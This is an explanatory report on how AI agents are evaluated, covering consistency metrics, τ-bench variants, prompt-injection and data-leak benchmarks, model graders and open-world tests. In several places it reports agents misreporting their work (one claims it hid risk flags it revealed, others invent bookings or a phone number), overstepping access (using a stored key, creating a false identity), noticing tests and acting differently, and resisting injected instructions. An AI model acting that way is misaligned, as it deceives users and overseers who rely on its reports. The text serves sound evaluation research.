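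Both measures equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1, and the gap between them widens as *k* grows. For an agent with a 90% chance of success on every run, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or nearly 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

The 43% holds only if every task is equally risky, as the table shows for three agents that all average 90%.

| Success rate on each task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
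| 90% on every task | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate it.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents that they built at Sierra, a company that develops such agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has tools and a written policy to follow. The grader checks that the final database matches the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and that the agent gave the customer any information they asked for. The customer's wording changes between runs, but the facts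 of the case stay the same.

The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop, the chance of succeeding on a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every shop task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have nearly always succeeded on some of the tasks.

The agents failed more often on tasks that required more changes to the database, as one would expect if errors compound. Some errors also could not be undone. The shop's policy allowed only one exchange per order, and in one run GPT-4o exchanged one item and then could not exchange the customer's other item.

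Sierra has since extended the benchmark several times. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added phone support, where the simulated customer also has tools and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. Frontier models now routinely succeed on more than 80% of the shop, airline and phone tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

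A newer set of 97 banking tasks is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 698 internal documents to search, some of which describe tools that the agent can use only after finding them. A task requires 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded 25.5% of the time. Even when the researchers provided the necessary documents, no model did better than about 40%, so most of the difficulty lies in applying the rules.

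| Model on the banking tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 ÷ pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 55% |

The last column shows the chance that, after one success on a task, three more runs of it would also succeed. By this measure GPT-5.5 is more consistent as well as more capable. Some of the gain may come from the set-up, because Sierra's later test gave every model three ways to search the documents. An agent that succeeds in all four runs on a fifth of its tasks is still far from reliable enough to run a bank's support desk.

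Two other extensions test conditions that the original left out. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports success rates of 26% to 38% for spoken conversations with background noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply. A shop that moved its refund agent from email to the telephone could not rely on the email results. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a customer-service agent from a business's records. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while versions written by experts passed 82.2%.

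Faulty tasks distort measures of consistency as well as average scores. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that the original still contains tasks with no solution and tasks with no single correct outcome. An agent fails an impossible task every time, which looks like perfect consistency. If a task has two acceptable outcomes and the grader accepts only one, an agent that varies between them is wrongly scored as inconsistent.

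Inconsistency on these tasks is still common. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs of each of 200 tasks from the shop, airline and phone sets. GPT-5-mini both succeeded and failed on 123 of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. The researchers had first screened the full set of 278 tasks with another model, so the shares may differ for the whole benchmark. A single failure in 50 runs was enough to count a task as inconsistent. Tests with fewer runs miss many such tasks, because an agent with a 95% success rate on a task will pass all five of five runs about 77% of the time.

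### Whether reliability has risen with capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike | Outcomes, actions and costs over five runs |
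| Robustness | Whether small changes lower success | Accuracy with reworded instructions, reformatted data or failing tools, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent's own rating of each run from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are | A language model's reading of the trajectory |

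The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The team reports safety separately because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that involve web browsing and files, and from the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. As in METR's early tests, results varied between runs even for models whose randomness the team could set to zero.

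Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models coped well when the team made tools time out or return errors, but several did noticeably worse when the team reworded an instruction. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

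The last finding depends partly on how the team scores consistency of outcomes. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is

(2*p* − 1)²,

averaged over tasks. An agent that approves three out of five identical refund requests has a *p* of 0.6 and scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the team's online table of airline results, lists one agent with 78.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.50, and another with 32.1% accuracy and a consistency of 0.69. (All 13 consistency figures in the March 2026 version match multiples of 1/26, so they probably give the share of the 26 tasks on which every run agreed. Rabanser and colleagues later corrected an error in their formula.) The second agent is more consistent largely because it is consistently wrong.

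Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, which affects their headline result. Performance on Sierra's banking tasks more than doubled within months by pass^4, which measures how often an agent succeeds on all four attempts at a task. The two results are compatible, since a model can go from consistently failing some tasks to consistently completing them without scoring any higher on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure. A shop that wants correct refunds should care more about pass^k. The consistency score shows whether the remaining failures fall on particular requests, which the shop could give to a person.

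One objection to measuring consistency is that better capability will solve the problem, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it. Even a model with 95% accuracy could have a pass^8 as low as 66%. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 could not fall below 92%, so the objection will be stronger if agents reach that level on realistic tasks.

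The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, five runs give little information about any single task. Averages over many tasks are steadier, though the airline results cover only 26. The small overall gain is therefore better evidence that reliability does not automatically improve as fast as capability than it is of the size of the gap.

### Which measure suits which decision

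El Filali and Bedar distinguish two purposes of evaluation: warning people before a model reaches a dangerous capability, and informing decisions such as whether to deploy an agent or give it more autonomy. Pass@k is the right measure for the first purpose. If an agent breaks into a server in only 5% of attempts, an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in. For the same reason, one successful demonstration on a long task can be enough for a warning. However, pass@50 overstates the danger if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked or if failed attempts alert the server's owner.

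Pass@k also suits some ordinary work. A programmer can ask a coding agent for several fixes, run the tests and keep the one that passes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this kind of human review is why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. They would require more consistency as the person's role shrinks. They also suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase. A minimum score for consistency makes sense only alongside one for accuracy.

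For unattended work, pass^k is most suitable when the agent repeats the same job. If an agent reconciles the shop's accounts every evening with a 90% success rate, it gets through a five-day week without an error only 59% of the time. But each customer usually requests a refund once, so a pass^8 of 43% does not mean that 57% of customers get the wrong refund. With 1,000 requests a week and a 90% average, the shop should expect about 100 errors, whether they are concentrated in warranty disputes or spread at random. Repeated runs show whether the shop can predict where those errors will occur.

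If repeated runs show that the agent can make errors on any case, the shop might still let it act when it is confident and send the other cases to an employee. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of the models they tested, the employee would also have to check the refunds that the agent was confident about.

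## How agents are tested for harmful behaviour

An agent can pay every refund correctly and still do harm in the process. Harm is harder to grade than accuracy because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user authorised. Suppose the refund agent deletes a folder of old customer photographs. If the shop's manager asked for that, the agent did its job. If the manager only asked it to fix a "disk full" error, the agent may have destroyed evidence the shop needs in a dispute. The folder is gone in both cases, so a grader that checks only the final state can't distinguish them.

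The grader has to know what the user asked for, what the organisation's rules allow and who will see the result. People who know all this can still disagree. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that annotators interpreted some tasks differently. One borderline question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

An agent can also cause harm partway through a run that ends well. For example, the refund agent could read other customers' orders before paying the right sum. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that evaluators should check whether an agent kept to its constraints during the run as well as what it produced at the end.

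### Tools imitated by a language model

Testing an agent on a working payment system risks losing real money, and building a convincing copy takes time. ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, avoided both problems by using a language model to simulate the tools. If the agent asked to transfer £5,000, the model wrote the reply that a bank's software might have sent. Evaluators could test an agent with tools that nobody had built, in situations where a mistake with real tools would leak private data or lose money.

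However, the imitated tools may respond differently each time. Seah and colleagues used 25 ToolEmu tasks but wrote the tools by hand, because they needed consistent replies to compare agents across languages. Hand-written tools can be unrealistic too. Their simulated GitHub search rejected some syntax that the real site accepts, and agents kept using it. Tests with imitated tools can reveal kinds of mistakes worth investigating, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an agent would make those mistakes with the real tools.

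### Hostile instructions in ordinary data

Prompt injection is already a practical danger. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests whether agents resist an attacker's instructions planted in some of the data they read. It has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat program Slack, along with 629 security test cases. A program checks the final state and the agent's tool calls to see whether the attack succeeded. Evaluators also measure whether the agent finished the user's task, so it can't do well just by ignoring all incoming data.

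This design removes much of the ambiguity about context, because the user never authorised the attacker's goal. But a good score shows resistance only to the attacks in the test, which the paper describes as relatively simple. The *AgentDojo* page for the version in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, also calls the settings simple. A US government version, *AgentDojo Inspect*, fixes bugs, removes low-quality tasks and adds a command-line setting, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

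An agent can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, agents sometimes copied the attacker's text as ordinary data without treating it as an instruction. These agents did no harm, but their runs gave little evidence of whether they would resist a more convincing attack.

In real work, an agent should also follow some instructions from third parties, such as a supplier's email explaining how to return a faulty kettle. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, gives more weight to these helpful instructions and to longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn to check whether a model that screens an agent's actions can stop attacks without stopping useful work.

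### Real tools in a sandbox

In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents a real command line, file system, web browser and programming environment inside a sandbox. The websites were local copies of software that companies use to share files, store code and track work. Other language models played colleagues and customers, some of whom tried to manipulate the agent. The team wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to produce variations, bringing the total to 356.

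A program checked each run for actual damage, such as a deleted file. A language model also read the record of each run to find unsafe actions that the agent had attempted but not completed. The table gives the language model's judgements of four of the seven models tested. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Unsafe, among tasks that reached the risky point | Tasks that never reached it | Unsafe, among all tasks |
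|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 43% | 41% |

GPT-5 behaved unsafely much less often than GPT-4o once it reached the risky point in a task, but it also reached that point more often. The share of all tasks in which it behaved unsafely was therefore only about two percentage points lower. A more capable agent can encounter risks that a less capable agent doesn't get far enough to reach.

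Many failures followed innocent requests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user had a harmful aim, but in 86% of tasks where the user meant no harm and nobody else interfered. In one harmless task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code because that was an easy way to finish the job. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach it to notice risks when the request is innocent.

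Because the tools are real, this design can show what damage an agent's actions would cause, but not how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, since the designers put a danger in every task. The 356 tasks derive from 80 original problems, so they provide less independent evidence than 356 unrelated tasks would. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

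### The international exercise of 2025

In 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, along with the European Commission, tried out agent tests together. The announcement came in July, when their network met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

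Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from existing benchmarks, including ToolEmu and AgentDojo. Some were harmful requests, and others contained an attacker's hidden instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could mishandle, for example by posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

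Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. The overall pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly higher than in the other languages, but only Model A did better in English. In an earlier exercise that tested conversation instead of agents, the highest pass rates reached about 99%. That exercise used different models and tasks, so the move to agents may explain only part of the gap.

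The pass rates probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent failed an innocent task if it leaked a password, but also if it refused the request or couldn't operate its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks for one of the last two reasons, neither of which involves a leak.

The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity, which tested ability more than harmful behaviour. Participants gave two other models ten attempts at each hacking challenge. In one set of 79 challenges, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the challenges, and the other model did so on 57%. The fraud and leakage tests ran each task only once per model and language, so chance may have decided many of their individual results.

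Small changes to the prompt and the removal of single tools had no significant effect on the hacking scores. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports that agents met faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse when testers raised its randomness setting, but the summary attributes this result to Model F.

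### Data leaks in routine work

Institutes in Singapore and South Korea later ran a narrower test with no attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three unnamed models 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming a new employee or answering a question about a late delivery. The files the agents needed also held passwords, health details or notes meant only for colleagues. Each institute designed six of the jobs, built its own set-up and ran all 12 jobs ten times with each model.

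The testers scored correctness and safety separately, and counted a safety criterion only if the agent had reached the step where it could have gone wrong. This avoids the main flaw in the 2025 pass rates. The difference can be large. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in an earlier round with different models, 82% of the safety criteria never applied to the weakest model in South Korea's set-up.

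No model was both correct and safe throughout. The table shows the share of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion, for all 12 jobs combined. Singapore's figures leave out 17 runs that reached the step limit.

| Model | Singapore's set-up | South Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| B | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| C | 21.4% | 22.5% |

In Singapore's runs of the late-delivery job, models A and C met every correctness criterion, but neither had a fully safe run. The customer, played by another language model, kept asking for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent had to keep confidential. Model B met every safety criterion and 97% of the correctness criteria, so an agent could do the job well without leaking information as A and C did.

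In another job, much like the refund agent's, a customer wanted her money back for a faulty headset, but an internal record marked her as a critical risk. The rules required the agent to pass the case to a supervisor without telling her about the record. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not share the risk flags, listed them in its message to her anyway, and then reported that it had not revealed them. A grader that relied on the agent's reasoning or its report would have passed the run.

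Agents also claimed to have done things they had not done. One reported a flight booking that it had never confirmed, and entered the flights in a real calendar. The simulated users also made errors. In one run, the model playing the customer invented a confirmation number and flight times after the agent said it couldn't find the booking. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to act as an assistant.

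The safety results were fairly similar in the two set-ups. On each institute's six jobs, the share of fully safe runs differed by less than eight percentage points for every model. Correctness varied more. On the jobs that Singapore designed, Model B was fully correct in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of South Korea's. Safety had also varied in the earlier round, when one model was fully safe in 57% of runs in one set-up and 35% in the other. A different team testing the same model is therefore likely to get a different safety percentage.

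### Model graders compared with people

AgentDojo's grader is an ordinary program, but *OpenAgentSafety* and the joint tests of fraud and data leakage relied on language models to judge the runs, because people would take a long time to read them. A model grader can take context into account, unlike the faulty tests in coding benchmarks, but it can also misread that context. The model graders' reliability depended heavily on what the evaluators asked them to decide.

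| Test | What the grader decided | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Whether a whole run passed or failed | 15% to 36% for one grader, 23% to 41% for the other, depending on language |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Whether a run was safe, unsafe or never reached the risk | 39%, or 25% without runs that people judged had never reached the risk |
| Baek and colleagues | The answer to one yes/no question | 0.7% in Singapore's sample, 4.4% in South Korea's |

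According to UK AISI, the two graders in the 2025 exercise disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, averaged over languages, usually because the graders were too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as innocent. In *OpenAgentSafety*, people judged 72% of a sample of GPT-4o's runs unsafe, while the model grader judged 36% unsafe. The benchmark's unsafe rates may therefore be too low.

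Baek and colleagues got better agreement between the grader and people by asking narrower questions. They asked whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, instead of whether it disclosed sensitive information. Counting disagreements by answer makes the improvement look larger than it is, because each run involved about 11 questions on average. In Singapore's sample, the grader and the people disagreed on only three of 408 answers, but these affected three of the 36 runs, or 8%. South Korea's sample had 18 disagreements, which could have affected up to half of its 36 runs.

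Most of the remaining disagreements were about interpretation. In one run, an agent had to summarise bug reports without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The grader marked the run as safe because the summary contained no secrets. The human annotator objected that the agent had never encountered the risk, so the run hadn't tested its safety. The annotator seems right, since a slightly more diligent agent might have read the reports and leaked the secrets.

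Narrow questions require someone to think of each harm in advance. Singapore AISI describes this as slow work and says it is hard to be sure the list is complete. A grader with a question about API keys will reliably catch a leaked key, but it may pass an email that reveals a customer's home address if nobody wrote a question about addresses. Broad questions can catch harms that nobody anticipated, but the model's answers to them are much less reliable. Evaluators could use both and have people check any run that a broad question flags.

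### When an agent notices the test

A safety result is also less informative if the agent behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The joint exercises measured this evaluation awareness by searching trajectories for remarks about a simulation or demo. Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B among the 156 English tasks. The true numbers may be higher, because a model may notice a test without writing about it.

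In some recorded cases, models behaved worse when they noticed a test, the opposite of what evaluators usually worry about. In the 2025 exercise, an agent created a false identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and described the work as an exercise. If it would have refused a request it believed was real, the test overstated the danger.

The evidence from 2026 is just as ambiguous. Baek and colleagues found explicit awareness of being tested only in the flight-booking job. When the website rejected a card, one agent decided that the site was a demo and looked for a test payment button. When the site wouldn't open, another agent invented a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment". In their reasoning, both agents linked what they did to this awareness. But the website had failed in both runs, and the agents might have improvised anyway. To separate the two causes,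 evaluators would have to run the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test.

Testers can remove the clues that help an agent recognise a test. Singapore AISI reports that older benchmarks had obviously artificial data, such as email addresses at example.com and websites that ran on the tester's own computer. The two institutes used plausible names and data, disguised the local addresses and based their tools on widely used MCP servers. Agents then showed explicit awareness of being tested in only one of the 12 jobs in the June report. This is encouraging, but the models and tasks had also changed, so the added realism may not fully explain the result.

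A shop could test an agent on real cases by replaying last month's refund requests with a copy of its database. Because the messages would contain no invented details, the agent would probably have fewer clues that it was being tested, and the test would match the shop's own mix of work. The payment system would still have to be a copy, however, and the agent might notice that no money ever arrives. The shop would also have to protect its customers' data during the test.

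### Whether a pass carries over to another job

Model B's results show that an agent that is safe in one job may not be safe in another. It completed one of the employee-welcome jobs correctly and safely in all 20 runs, ten in each set-up. In another job, it had to move settings from a private code store to a public one without publishing the passwords among them. In South Korea's set-up, Model B moved the settings correctly in every run, but at most a tenth of the runs were fully safe.

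On the jobs that Singapore designed, at least 98% of Model B's runs were fully safe in either set-up. On the jobs that South Korea designed, 60% were fully safe in one set-up and 53% in the other. Model B was still the safest of the three models overall on each institute's jobs, though with so few models, this could be partly luck. A good result in one area may therefore help a buyer choose between models, as capability scores do, but it doesn't predict how often the chosen model will fail elsewhere.

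Results carried over better between similar jobs. In both the late-delivery job and the refund job, the agent had to keep internal information from a customer. In South Korea's set-up, models A and C were fully safe in at most 20% of runs on each job, while Model B was almost always safe on both. If the shop's agent leaks supplier prices when a customer asks about a delivery, the shop has good reason to expect leaks in its refund work too.

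An agent's resistance to one kind of danger is weaker evidence that it will resist another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did far better with harmful requests than with harmless ones, and the agent-safety benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared agreed only weakly. The way an attack reaches the agent may also matter. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings using two attack routes, and its title suggests that testing only one route can miss failures through the other.

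Adding a single line to an agent's instructions can also make it behave harmfully after it has passed a test. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, showed four models examples of reckless financial advice and then asked about unrelated subjects such as a medical emergency. People judged between 0% and 6% of each model's answers harmful or misleading. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the pattern of the examples, the figure rose to between 11% and 83%. They collected only 18 answers per model in each condition, and the models had no tools. But a shop might easily tell its agent to "be consistent with earlier replies" after testing it, without expecting this to affect safety.

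Jackson and Khan also point out that an agent that drafts emails for a person to check might get the same benchmark score as one that sends them itself. The shop could reasonably treat a passed test on refunds as some evidence of how the agent would handle exchanges, if the tools, rules and permissions stay the same. The shop should run new safety tests before it lets the agent send messages without approval or post anything on a public website.

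## Long tasks in real settings

An evaluator could give the refund agent one long job in the real world and read the record of everything it did. Unlike a test on copied data, this could show how the agent copes with a payment company that rejects its forms or a courier that takes ten days to reply. Kapoor and colleagues call this open-world evaluation and propose it as a complement to benchmarks.

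They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because developers can train for them and because benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as vague instructions and unexpected replies. Training for a score can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that always guesses does better on multiple-choice medical questions but gives doctors worse advice.

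An agent's score can be too low when it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) or exceeds a website's limit on requests. Evaluators don't have time to help it past such obstacles on hundreds of tasks. Cost keeps benchmark tasks short. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a single piece of software, and at that price, testing each model on a benchmark of 300 tasks would cost about $6 million.

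Kapoor and colleagues are more interested in what an agent can do at its best than in its average performance, which takes large samples to estimate. To see an agent's best performance, evaluators can run one task with a generous budget and help the agent past incidental obstacles. Abilities that agents show today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, so seeing them early gives companies and governments time to prepare.

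An open-world evaluation typically has five features. The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services, and each task would take a person days or weeks. The evaluation has only one or a few tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the run mainly by reading its trajectory closely. A test doesn't need all five. Kapoor and colleagues include an agent playing a Pokémon game in a sandbox, because it was one very long task that people judged by watching what the agent did.

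### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to run such tests regularly. In the first, an agent had to write an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The team kept the app simple because it was more interested in the publishing process than in the code. To publish an app, a developer has to obtain certificates for signing it, put a privacy policy on a public web page, prepare screenshots, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers.

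The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold. It had extensive control of a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The setup took about eight hours of human work and cost $50. The team also did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple.

In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. The rest was spent checking whether Apple had decided, because the team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. During the wait, the agent began, without being asked, to hand these checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.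 The total alone would greatly overstate what it costs an agent to produce an app.

People intervened five times. The team counts four of these interventions as unavoidable: Apple prevents software from approving certain security prompts, a person had to authorise the app's release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find the login details the team had given it and asked for help. When a team member suggested reusing those details, the agent searched its files, found a stored access key and carried on without signing in.

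The agent made another error that nobody noticed at the time. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered a made-up one from a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway. A grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed the error, but the team found it by reading the record of the agent's actions.

It is hard to predict when an agent will ask for missing information and when it will invent it, and this agent did both in one run. The test may have encouraged it to invent information, because the team had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help. Kapoor and colleagues defend telling it, arguing that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. That argument is good for capability but weaker for honesty, since an agent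 that loses credit for asking questions has a reason to make up the answers.

The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page has a screenshot with visible formatting errors, so Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the test didn't show whether the agent could respond to a rejection. Still, the team thought the risk of spam serious enough to warn Apple four weeks before announcing the result. After setting up the system once, a spammer could submit many apps at roughly $25 each, although people might still have to handle the security prompts.

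### Research without an answer key

The agent learned from the App Store what to submit and whether it had succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less guidance. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

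Other teams have sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test, partly because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many cheaply generated papers and announce only the accepted ones.

One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personality traits" by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model and additional computing power for experiments.

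The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found and fixed the fault. People had to remove only one technical obstacle, a bug in OpenClaw. In a survey before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

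The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones, but the agents went wrong in deciding which ideas to pursue. The agent studying traits had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, once it had some basic positive results. The agent designing the alarm tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours using small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it wanted could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

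The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days passed, and both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

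Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of the study's coauthors blame faulty reasoning. The feedback available in each kind of work probably also matters. A crash produces a specific error message, and the agent can confirm a fix by running the program, but a rejection doesn't tell a researcher what to try instead. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

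More time might not have helped, since the agents didn't use the budget they had. To check whether OpenClaw was limiting the agents, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It did find some data that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

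Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. The scores were so low that bias alone seems unlikely to explain them, but the result may not apply to more routine research. Agents have already beaten human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model.

### A shop and a compiler

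Kapoor and colleagues also survey ten earlier open-world evaluations, including one in which an agent ran a business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

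Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models ran a shop and loss-making weeks became rare. But Anthropic also gave the agent customer records, a display of what each item had cost, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Any of these changes might have improved the results, so the profits don't show how much better the newer models were at running the shop.

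Anthropic added a second agent as a manager, partly to stop the first from being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the full price. A test that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement.

People did a lot of work in both phases. They stocked the shelves, approved purchases because the agent could not pay suppliers itself, and rescued it from bad deals. In the second phase, the agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The designer of a simulated shop would probably not include that problem. Anthropic has not disclosed what the experiment cost.

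The $20,000 software project was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents worked on it at once, over nearly 2,000 sessions. They wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the finished compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Carlini did not actively intervene while they worked, but *Link* (2026), a short summary of the project, points out that he first had to design the tests, scaffolding and feedback that let them work without him.

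The agents could check each change against those tests, while the agents studying traits and alarms had no equivalent. Still, Kapoor and colleagues report that the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC, a widely used free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing a bug tended to break something that had worked.

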